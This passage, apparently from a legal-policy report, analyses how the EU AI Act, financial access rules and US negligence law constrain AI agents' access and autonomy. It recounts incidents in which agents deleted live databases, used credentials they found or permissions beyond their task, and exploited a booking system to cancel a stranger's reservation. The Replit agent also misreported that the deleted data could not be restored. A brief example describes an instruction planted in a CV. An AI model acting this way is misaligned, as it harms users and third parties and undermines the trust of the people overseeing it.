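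NYDFS acted on OneMain's access failures without showing that they had harmed anyone. The order describes three exposures of customers' data but attributes two to outside vendors and one to faulty code in a software update. A OneMain spokeswoman acknowledged the shared accounts and default passwords but said they had caused "zero customer harm", according to American Banker's *New York regulators fine OneMain $4.25 million over cybersecurity practices*. This makes the case a better model than Ring for preventing damage, because examiners can find excess access that no victim knows about. Enforcement was still slow, since the order came about four years after the later audits.

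Both cases concern access by people rather than AI agents. A regulator that brought a similar case over an agent would have to settle whether the agent was a "user", or rely on a broader duty, as the FTC did.

### What an agent may decide

Suppose the lender narrows its agent's access so that the agent can open only the file of the borrower it is talking to, and can change only that borrower's payment date. This would probably satisfy all three access rules. But the agent could still refuse a reasonable request, or move a payment to a date when the borrower can't pay, without anyone checking its decision.

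Like the minimum necessary rule, the access rules don't limit an agent's autonomy or the choice of model. They also don't require the lender to consider whether it needs an agent to change a date that the borrower could pick from a calendar. They are meant to protect information and the systems that hold it, and a bad decision about a payment date may not compromise the security of either.

New York's definition of a "cybersecurity event" covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to an information system, or to disrupt or misuse one. It would probably count as misuse if an attacker's planted instruction made the agent change other borrowers' payment dates, but probably not if the agent chose a bad date because it misunderstood a borrower.

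The EU standard comes closest to limiting autonomy. Its separation of duties could stop an agent from approving its own payments, though Article 21 doesn't require the second approver to be human. When a firm changes its software or security settings, it must document the purpose and scope of the change, and the approver must be independent of the requester. A team that wanted to give its agent more access might therefore need someone else's approval. But once the team had that approval, the access rules wouldn't stop the agent from using its new permissions on its own.

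## What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The access rules in health and finance mostly don't limit an agent's autonomy. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses autonomy directly, but only in "high-risk" systems. The supplier of such a system must design it to reduce risks and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that the task needs a system that capable or autonomous. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

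### What makes a system high-risk

Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already regulates and that an outside body must assess, such as many medical devices. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including choosing whom to hire), essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

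A system with a listed use is still exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants wouldn't, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people's characteristics.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the supplier states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and not on its access. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can read only CVs. Administrator rights over a company's whole network don't by themselves make an agent high-risk.

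Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification, adding human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The draft also treats linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third send the rejections.

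The Act thus gives companies some reason to prefer a narrower tool, since a narrow enough one avoids the high-risk duties, but no similar reason to reduce autonomy. Aguirre's liability proposal would reward both narrower tools and reduced autonomy.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and separate guidelines on the duties of suppliers and users are still to come. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

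### Providers and deployers

The Act calls the supplier a "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their authority, except for personal purposes.

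An employer that buys a finished tool to screen CVs is a deployer. If it builds its own agent instead, it becomes a provider even if it never sells the agent, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns. It then has to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. Many organisations assemble agents from a general-purpose model and their own tools, so some that think of themselves as mere users will probably count as providers.

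A deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which means making a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, if a vendor assessed its screening tool only for ranking applicants, and an employer connects it to email so that it can reject people by itself, the employer has probably taken on all the provider's duties.

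This rule discourages deployers from giving an agent more power than the provider assessed. But if the provider assessed the tool for sending rejections, the employer can use that function even if it doesn't need to.

### The provider's duty to design out risk

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which has the amended text on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended, and to estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse. Under Article 9(5), the provider must then eliminate or reduce these risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must also, where appropriate, control the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

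Suppose an agent that screens job applications can email anyone. An applicant could plant an instruction in a CV that makes the agent send other people's CVs to a stranger. The provider could limit the email tool to the address of the applicant whose file is open. This is clearly feasible and would reduce a foreseeable risk to applicants' privacy, which is a fundamental right in the EU. Article 9(5) therefore seems to require this limit or something equally effective. On this reading, the article would make some of OWASP's advice on excessive functionality legally binding.

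The provider can still argue for a broader design. Article 9 covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce, and it calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but legislators softened this wording.

The provider also decides what the system is for. If it sells an agent that "manages recruitment from first contact to job offer", the agent may need to email referees, managers and recruitment agencies. The provider would still have to address the risk of leaks, but could no longer do so by limiting the tool to one address.

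Article 9 does even less to limit capability. A provider could feasibly switch to a weaker model, but Article 9 would require this only if it reduced risk, and a weaker model may be easier to fool. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Those thresholds could define a "sufficient" model, but the provider doesn't have to test whether a weaker model also meets them.

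### Oversight that matches autonomy

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Article 14(3) requires the oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider builds these measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

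- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

More autonomy therefore requires more oversight. A provider can usually comply by adding oversight and leaving the autonomy as it is.

Human oversight may not always work for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over an agent, because people would have to follow its behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse its actions. A recruiter who finds an agent's mistake the next morning can put a rejected applicant back on the list, but can't recall a confidential file that the agent has emailed to someone else.

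If no available oversight is good enough, the provider has to make the agent ask permission more often, remove its irreversible actions, or keep it off the market. Article 14 therefore limits autonomy to what people can effectively oversee, which may be far more than the task needs. A screening agent that handles 10 applications a week is easy to oversee, so the provider could let it reject people automatically even though a recruiter could easily make those decisions.

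### The deployer's duties

Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the text from before the 2026 amendments, requires a deployer to:

- take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that the deployer controls that data
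- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if following the instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The duty to follow instructions can limit an AI system's autonomy. If the instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, an employer that lets the agent reject applicants on its own breaks the law. But the provider writes the instructions. It may want strict ones, because they shift responsibility to the deployer, or loose ones, because deployers will pay more for a product that saves them more work. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to ask for stricter instructions.

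The duty on input data comes closest to limiting access. The Act's definition of input data includes data the system acquires directly, so it should cover whatever an agent looks up through its tools. If the screening agent searches applicants' social media for holiday photos, the employer would struggle to explain why those are relevant to hiring.

Relevance is a weaker test than necessity, though. An applicant's full employment history may be relevant even if the last five years would be enough. The duty also covers only the data that the agent uses. It doesn't stop the employer from giving the agent access to thousands of staff files that it never opens, or permission to delete them.

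### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so it would cover a public hospital that uses AI to hire nurses but not an ordinary private employer.

According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, the deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and how they could be harmed. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the risks materialise. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to the text of the article on Springlex, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by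 the provider.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments. The template follows the same structure, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A hospital that had to write down how an automatic rejection could harm an applicant might decide to keep a recruiter involved. But it wouldn't have to consider a less autonomous agent, or explain why it had rejected one.

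The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further. An organisation planning to process personal data in a way likely to be high-risk must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, as Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* explains. If the remaining risk is high, it must consult the data protection authority before proceeding. An employer that uses an agent to profile applicants would often need such an assessment, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the information the provider has supplied.

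The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which could include rejecting job applicants. It therefore limits this agent's autonomy more directly than most of Article 26 does. But it protects people whose data an organisation processes, so it would do little to limit an agent that could shut down a factory's computers.

### The case for an implied duty

The Act does not explicitly require deployers to limit a system to the capability and autonomy its task needs, though one could argue that its articles, read together, imply this.

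Article 9 requires the provider to remove any function that adds risk and that the intended purpose doesn't need, because the provider can remove it. Article 14 bars the provider from offering more autonomy than people can oversee. Article 26 requires the deployer to work within both limits and supply the people who oversee the system. If an employer assigns one recruiter to check an agent that screens 2,000 applicants a day, the recruiter has about 14 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour day. The recruiter arguably lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, so the employer must hire more recruiters or let the agent do less.

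*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that oversight of an agent should start with a specification before the agent acts, continue while it runs and end with an inspection afterwards. It argues that this could be a legal obligation for deployers under Article 26, which it interprets as constraining how they use the system. A deployer that has to specify what an agent should do would find it harder to give the agent vague, unlimited authority.

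The duty to suspend a system also supports this argument, because it applies even when the deployer follows the instructions. A deployer that learns its agent is leaking applicants' data can't justify continuing to use it just because the provider allowed that use.

### The case against

The argument against reading Articles 26 and 27 as limiting a system to what its task needs starts from the fact that neither requires a deployer to compare its system with a less capable one. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A deployer that follows the instructions, staffs the oversight properly, uses relevant data and responds to risks has complied with Article 26, even if a much simpler system would have been enough.

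Article 26(10) sets an explicit necessity test for police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded biometric data, such as video footage. They must limit each use to what is "strictly necessary for the investigation of a specific criminal offence". Similarly, Article 14 requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. If Article 26 already implied a general duty to limit AI systems to the capability, autonomy and access their task needs, the strict limit on police would be partly redundant. The contrast with the GDPR's explicit necessity test also suggests that Article 26 implies no such duty, particularly since Article 26 refers to the data protection impact assessment, which contains that test.

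Breaches of Article 26 can also lead to large fines. A court would probably want clearer wording before letting a regulator fine a company for choosing an agent when a script would have worked.

### Which reading the text supports

The Act's text supports the second reading better for deployers. The 14-second recruiter is a good example of a breach, but the breach is a failure of oversight, which the employer could fix by hiring 20 more recruiters without changing the agent.

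Article 9(5) seems to require providers to remove functions and permissions that create avoidable risk and that the intended purpose doesn't need. This is close to a binding rule of least privilege, but the provider sets the purpose and has to address only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Commission hasn't settled the question. Its draft guidelines concern classification. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission has resisted pressure to interpret "high-risk" broadly, but this is at most weak evidence of how it will interpret the Act's duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to make agents one of its areas of work.

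Technical standards could make the provider's duty more specific, because the Act presumes that a provider complies with a requirement if it follows the official standard for it. A standard requiring providers to give each tool minimal permissions would be easier to check than the current wording, "technically feasible". But the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

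*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so a member state could require a stricter assessment before a public body deploys a system. On that reading, a state could require a public hospital to compare its screening agent with a simpler tool. The Act also explicitly allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. States have less room to add duties for providers, because the Act fully harmonises those duties.

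### Two agents at one employer

Suppose a private company uses two agents. One screens job applicants, and its vendor's instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection. The other answers internal IT requests, much like the agent at Dayos. It uses an account with administrator rights over the whole network.

The first agent is high-risk, but the second almost certainly isn't, because the AI Act doesn't list helping staff with their computers as a high-risk use. The table shows how the Act would treat the same choices for each agent once the high-risk duties apply.

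| The company's choice | Screening agent | IT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger model than the task needs, within the provider's instructions | No breach | No breach |
| Let the agent act without the approval its instructions require | Breach | No breach |
| Let it use irrelevant personal data | Breach | No breach, though the GDPR may forbid it |
| Leave it with access to files it never opens | Probably no breach by the company, though the vendor may have to prevent it | No breach |
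| Keep using it after learning that it threatens people's rights | Breach | Probably no breach of the high-risk rules |

The IT agent may well be the more dangerous of the two. An attacker who fooled it could lock every employee out or open the network to other attackers. The Act would still treat it as an ordinary chatbot. Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that this applies to agents that aren't high-risk. This requirement doesn't limit the agent's access, though DORA would if the company were a lender.

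A change of purpose could bring the IT agent under the high-risk rules. For example, the company might have the agent score employees by how often they needed help, then use the scores in performance reviews. Data Protection Report lists performance management among the high-risk purposes that can make a company a provider. As a provider, the company would have to apply Article 9 to the whole system, including the agent's administrator account, even though the agent's access hadn't changed.

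Conversely, the company could limit the screening agent to putting CVs into a common format, and the agent might then fall outside the rules. The company would have to find a vendor that offers such a version or build it itself.

### Dates and fines

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

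High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties start are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A vendor that launches a screening agent in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would apply to a competitor that launches a month later, although agents change so often that the exemption may not last long.

Once the duties apply, a large company that breaches Article 26 could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million. The same limits apply to providers that breach their obligations, including compliance with Articles 9 and 14. The Act as first adopted didn't list Article 27 among the breaches subject to these limits, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights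 assessment depended on national rules.

A market surveillance authority could act before anyone was harmed, for example if it found that an employer had ignored the instruction to have a recruiter confirm rejections. It could learn this from the employer's logs, but six months is a short time to keep them. For most Annex III uses the provider assesses its own system, so the authority may be the first outsider to check whether a function was necessary.

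The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but no authority can yet fine a deployer for breaching Article 26, because the duties in that article haven't taken effect. Authorities may not be ready to enforce them either. Member states had trouble appointing enforcers, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

The Commission has begun to use its powers over developers of general-purpose models, which come under separate rules. Uuk reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security practices. The answers may reveal a good deal about agents that got out of their test environments, but the questions don't cover whether a company that uses an agent gave it too much access. A fine also wouldn't compensate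 people harmed by an agent. They would have to rely on national law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

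## Negligence liability for agents with too much access

People harmed by an AI agent can often sue whoever deployed it for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence law applies to almost everyone, including companies whose agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. But it requires only reasonable care, and a deployer may meet that standard while giving an agent more access than its task needs.

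### Four agents and what they could reach

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

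During the freeze, the agent didn't need write access, and for development work it probably needed only a test copy of the data. The deletion couldn't have happened without access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had started separating development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions "categorically", according to NDTV.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in 2026. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that a coding agent working in a test environment ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found a token (a key that software uses to log in) elsewhere in the company's files and used it to delete the volume. The token was for managing web domains, but it could also delete live data.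 PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane, says Railway gave no warning of this and that he would never have stored the token had he known.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says narrower tokens were available, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The narrower tokens he describes are mostly limited to particular projects, and he doesn't say that they limit what can be done there. A token for the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the site's data. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token out of files the agent could read.

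In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending, had a 13-hour outage in part of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which human error had made broader than expected.

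Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That may be a good defence of Kiro, but it supports the view that the access was too broad. The correct permissions might well have prevented the outage, though it is hard to be sure because neither account explains what access Kiro needed for its task.

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had interfered with an Australian gym's booking system. The user, identified only as Andrew, was running OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on Anthropic's Claude model. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant had already found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving up. The assistant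 found that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the assistant couldn't undo the removal.

The task required access only to Andrew's own bookings. The extra access came from the booking software, so Andrew couldn't have removed it by choosing a narrower login. International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the website showed members limits that the underlying system didn't enforce. Restricting the assistant to the website's own buttons might therefore have prevented the cancellation. Requiring Andrew's approval before each change might also have prevented it, by limiting the assistant's autonomy instead of its access.

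Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in how the incident is seen. Crane and Railway each had reason to emphasise the other's mistakes, and Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The coding agents at Replit and PocketOS also wrote apologies explaining what they had done wrong. These apologies are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may be wrong.

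### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a company runs booking software for hair salons and uses an agent to fix bugs. The agent's account can delete the live database, which fixing bugs never requires. One night the agent deletes it, and the salons lose their appointments. To win a negligence claim, the salons would have to prove four things:

- Duty: the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
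- Breach: it didn't take that care, for example because it left the agent with the delete permission.
- Causation: the breach caused the loss, so the appointments would have survived if the company had taken reasonable care.
- Damage: they suffered a kind of loss for which the law gives compensation.

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

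A deployer can be negligent without knowing what its agent was doing. By contrast, International Business Times UK lists three Australian computer offences that might apply to the gym incident, and all three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew may not have known. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen the danger and guarded against it. Before August 2026, he could plausibly have argued that a reasonable person would not have, but that argument will be harder to make for the next person who lets an agent act freely on a booking system.

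### The price of a delete permission

A well-known way to judge whether a precaution was reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss if it happens.

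For example, removing the delete permission might cost the booking company $20,000 a year, because an engineer would have to do some of the agent's clean-up jobs by hand. If the agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The company should therefore remove the permission, assuming this would prevent the whole loss.

This result is sensitive to the assumptions:

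| Assumption | Expected loss prevented each year | Should the company spend $20,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss | $50,000 | Yes |
| 0.1% chance of a $10 million loss | $10,000 | No |
| 0.5% chance, but good backups reduce the loss to $1 million | $5,000 | No |
| 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss, but the agent could still overwrite records, so removing the permission prevents only 30% of it | $15,000 | No |

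The break-even probability for a $10 million loss is 0.2%, and nobody can measure the risk from a new kind of agent that precisely. Suppose 500 similar agents have each run for a year without causing such a loss. If the true probability were 0.5% a year, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no losses. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be about 61%. The result is evidence for the lower figure but doesn't rule out the higher one. It would take about 1,500 agent-years without such a loss to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.2%.

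The result can also depend on how a court handles this uncertainty. Suppose the evidence leaves the judge 40% confident that the annual probability is 0.5% and 60% confident that it is 0.1%. The average is 0.26%, which gives an expected loss of $26,000, so the company should have removed the permission. But the salons have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, and the true figure is more likely than not 0.1%, so a judge who used the most likely figure would find for the company. The average seems the better choice, because the company also had to decide about the permission without knowing the true probability.

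The formula can also favour a precaution other than removing the permission. Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours so that users can undo them. If a similar delay cost the booking company $5,000 a year, it would be worthwhile if it prevented 90% of the expected loss, or $45,000. Removing the permission as well would then cost another $20,000 to prevent at most the remaining $5,000 of expected loss. The company could therefore leave its agent with a permission it doesn't need and still be taking reasonable care.

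In practice, judges rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic. They usually ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula is more useful for structuring the lawyers' arguments. It favours claimants when the precaution takes a company almost no effort, such as ticking a "read-only" box, because the probability of harm then hardly matters.

### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

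Voluntary guidance doesn't bind the booking company, but the salons could use it as evidence. US courts often let juries consider safety codes and industry standards when deciding what care was reasonable, but don't treat them as conclusive. OWASP has listed excessive agency as a risk since 2023, so the company could hardly claim in 2026 that nobody had foreseen this kind of accident. The Five Eyes guidance would help show that security agencies considered narrow access and human approval sensible precautions. The company could use the same documents in its defence if it had followed them.

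A claimant can fairly rely only on guidance that existed at the time of the incident. Someone suing over the Replit deletion in July 2025 couldn't fairly rely on guidance the Five Eyes agencies published 10 months later, but could rely on OWASP's 2023 list. The guidance also has to be specific enough to apply. It's hard to tell from "Grant the minimum necessary" whether the booking company's agent needed to delete records during a clean-up, but a recommendation to require approval for irreversible actions clearly covers deleting the whole database.

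The gym incident shows how a defendant might answer such evidence. The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to the risks described in its guidance on agents. It repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and told individuals to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when other services or users might be involved. Andrew could argue that booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The advice on approval is harder for him to answer, although the directorate did not publish this version for individuals until after the incident.

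A warning from inside the company may be better evidence than any published guidance. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a Financial Times source who called the outages at Amazon "small but entirely foreseeable". If an engineer at the booking company had emailed a similar warning before the deletion, the salons' lawyers would probably cite it first.

Common practice in an industry doesn't settle whether a company was negligent. The company might reply that everyone in the industry gives agents broad access, and Zhu and colleagues' study of ChatGPT and Claude connectors suggests there is some truth in this. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tug owner liable even though most tug owners took no more care than he did. Two of the owner's tugs, which had no working radios, lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. With radios, the crews would have received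 warning of the storm, but most owners didn't supply them at the time. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

How far this helps the salons depends on the precaution. Radios were cheap and already worked. A login that can't delete the live database is similar, since databases have offered such logins for decades. Systems like Progent, which work out new permissions for each task, are much newer, and a company could reasonably say it was waiting to see whether they were reliable.

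The salons might also point out that the company removed the delete permission the week after the accident, much as Replit, Railway and Amazon tightened their controls. US courts generally don't allow evidence of later fixes, such as this one, to prove negligence, because admitting it would discourage people from making them. Courts may allow it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

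### Financial losses and contracts

Even a clear breach may not lead to compensation. Many courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. If a driver hits a salon's front window, the salon can usually recover the repair cost and the income it lost as a result. But it may be unable to recover income lost because the booking company's agent deleted its appointments, since the deletion didn't damage its premises.

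The salons could argue that the deleted records were their property. Courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose, and the booking company might own the database. PocketOS's customers would have faced a similar problem. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and some rental companies couldn't work without the software. Their main loss was probably missed business. Railway later recovered the data, which further weakens any argument that their property was damaged.

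Courts are more willing to compensate financial losses when the parties had a special relationship, or when a professional took responsibility for protecting someone's finances. But companies in such relationships usually have a contract, and courts often expect them to rely on it rather than on negligence law.

Contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay. If the booking company's terms limit its liability to a year's fees and a salon pays $100 a month, the salon may get no more than $1,200 for an outage that cost it $15,000. Courts often enforce such caps between businesses, though many make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate harm. According to NDTV, Replit offered Lemkin a refund, which may be small compared with the value of a company's live data.

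A contract can also help a claimant. If the company promised in it to follow OWASP's guidance, a salon could sue for breach of that promise without showing that the company acted unreasonably. The rule on pure economic loss wouldn't bar the claim, though the cap might limit the damages.

The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list had no contract with Andrew, so no liability cap would protect Andrew. But losing a place in a queue is hardly worth suing over, and a court might not count it as damage. An agent that did the same to 10,000 people could cause a lot of harm without giving any of them much reason to sue.

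### Showing that narrower access would have helped

To prove causation, a claimant has to show what would have happened with less access. This is easy if the agent used a permission it didn't need, as the booking company's agent did. It is harder if the agent might have caused the same harm with the access it did need. For example, without the delete permission, the booking company's agent might still have replaced all the appointments with blanks if it could edit every record.

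The PocketOS case would raise this problem if a court found that reasonable care required only a token limited to one project. PocketOS could argue that such a token might still have deleted the live database, so its failure to choose one made no difference. A claimant would do better to argue that reasonable care meant storing the token where the agent couldn't read it, since the agent then couldn't have used it.

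Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its outage does little to rule out the misconfigured permissions as a cause. Even if an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, the permissions were still necessary for the outage. The argument would matter in a claim that Kiro itself was defective.

Planted instructions would make causation harder to prove. If an attacker fooled the booking company's agent into deleting the database, the company could argue that the attacker's crime caused the loss. Courts often reject this argument when the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness, such as a theft from a shop the defendant left unlocked overnight. The many published warnings about prompt injection should make such attacks easier to foresee.

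Logs could settle many of these questions, but the deployer usually holds them, if they exist. The salons would need records of which account the agent used, which permissions that account had and what commands the agent sent. A US claimant can normally demand such records during a lawsuit, but it first needs enough of a case to file one.

### Dividing the loss between vendor and deployer

Several companies may have contributed to the PocketOS accident. PocketOS stored the token. Railway issued it with too much access and let it delete data with no way to undo the deletion. Anthropic supplied the model, and Cursor supplied the coding agent, which ran a destructive command even though its rules prohibited such commands unless the user asked for them. Tom's Hardware interprets Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some culpability.

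Suppose the booking company's cloud provider had made a similar mistake, and a jury found the company 70% at fault and the provider 30%. If the salons can recover $1 million, the company's share is $700,000 and the provider's is $300,000. Where liability is joint and several, the salons could collect the whole $1 million from either one. This helps the salons if one of the two businesses goes bankrupt, as a small software company might after losing its database.

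The company might also sue the provider for $2 million of its own losses. In a system that reduces compensation in proportion to the claimant's fault, it could recover at most 30% of that, or $600,000. If its contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees of $24,000, the company may recover only that amount. Deployers therefore shouldn't count on passing the cost of excess access to their providers.

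Whether the vendor or the deployer should have prevented the loss depends partly on who could have done so most cheaply. A vendor can add a warning or an undo period once for all its customers, but only the deployer knows that its agent fixes bugs and does not need to delete the database. A vendor that offers read-only access and explains it clearly has a fairly good defence. If the vendor offers only full access, even a careful deployer has little choice.

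### California's ban on blaming the AI

California passed Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) in 2025 to stop defendants from avoiding liability by blaming the AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers both vendors and deployers. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows.

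The booking company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent alone had decided to delete the database. The case would focus more on what the company had allowed the agent to do. But the law doesn't make the company automatically liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that claimants still have to prove every element of their case, including, for negligence, that the company failed to take ordinary care.

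The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as banning any evidence about an AI system's role. According to the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence would remain available. The law now explicitly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

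Although the booking company can't defend itself by saying "the agent did it on its own", it can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. Both arguments rely on the agent's surprising behaviour, but the permitted one is narrower because the company has to explain why the behaviour was unforeseeable. The salons can reply by citing OWASP's list and the reports about Replit and PocketOS.

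AB 316 may not have changed the results of many cases. The committee found no example of a defendant succeeding with the banned defence. In the best-known attempt to use it, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

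AB 316 is still useful because it prevents expensive arguments on the point. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, describes it as a simple guardrail. The law doesn't require companies to limit an agent's access, and it wouldn't affect a company that had given its agent far too much access until the agent harmed someone.

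### The EU's Product Liability Directive

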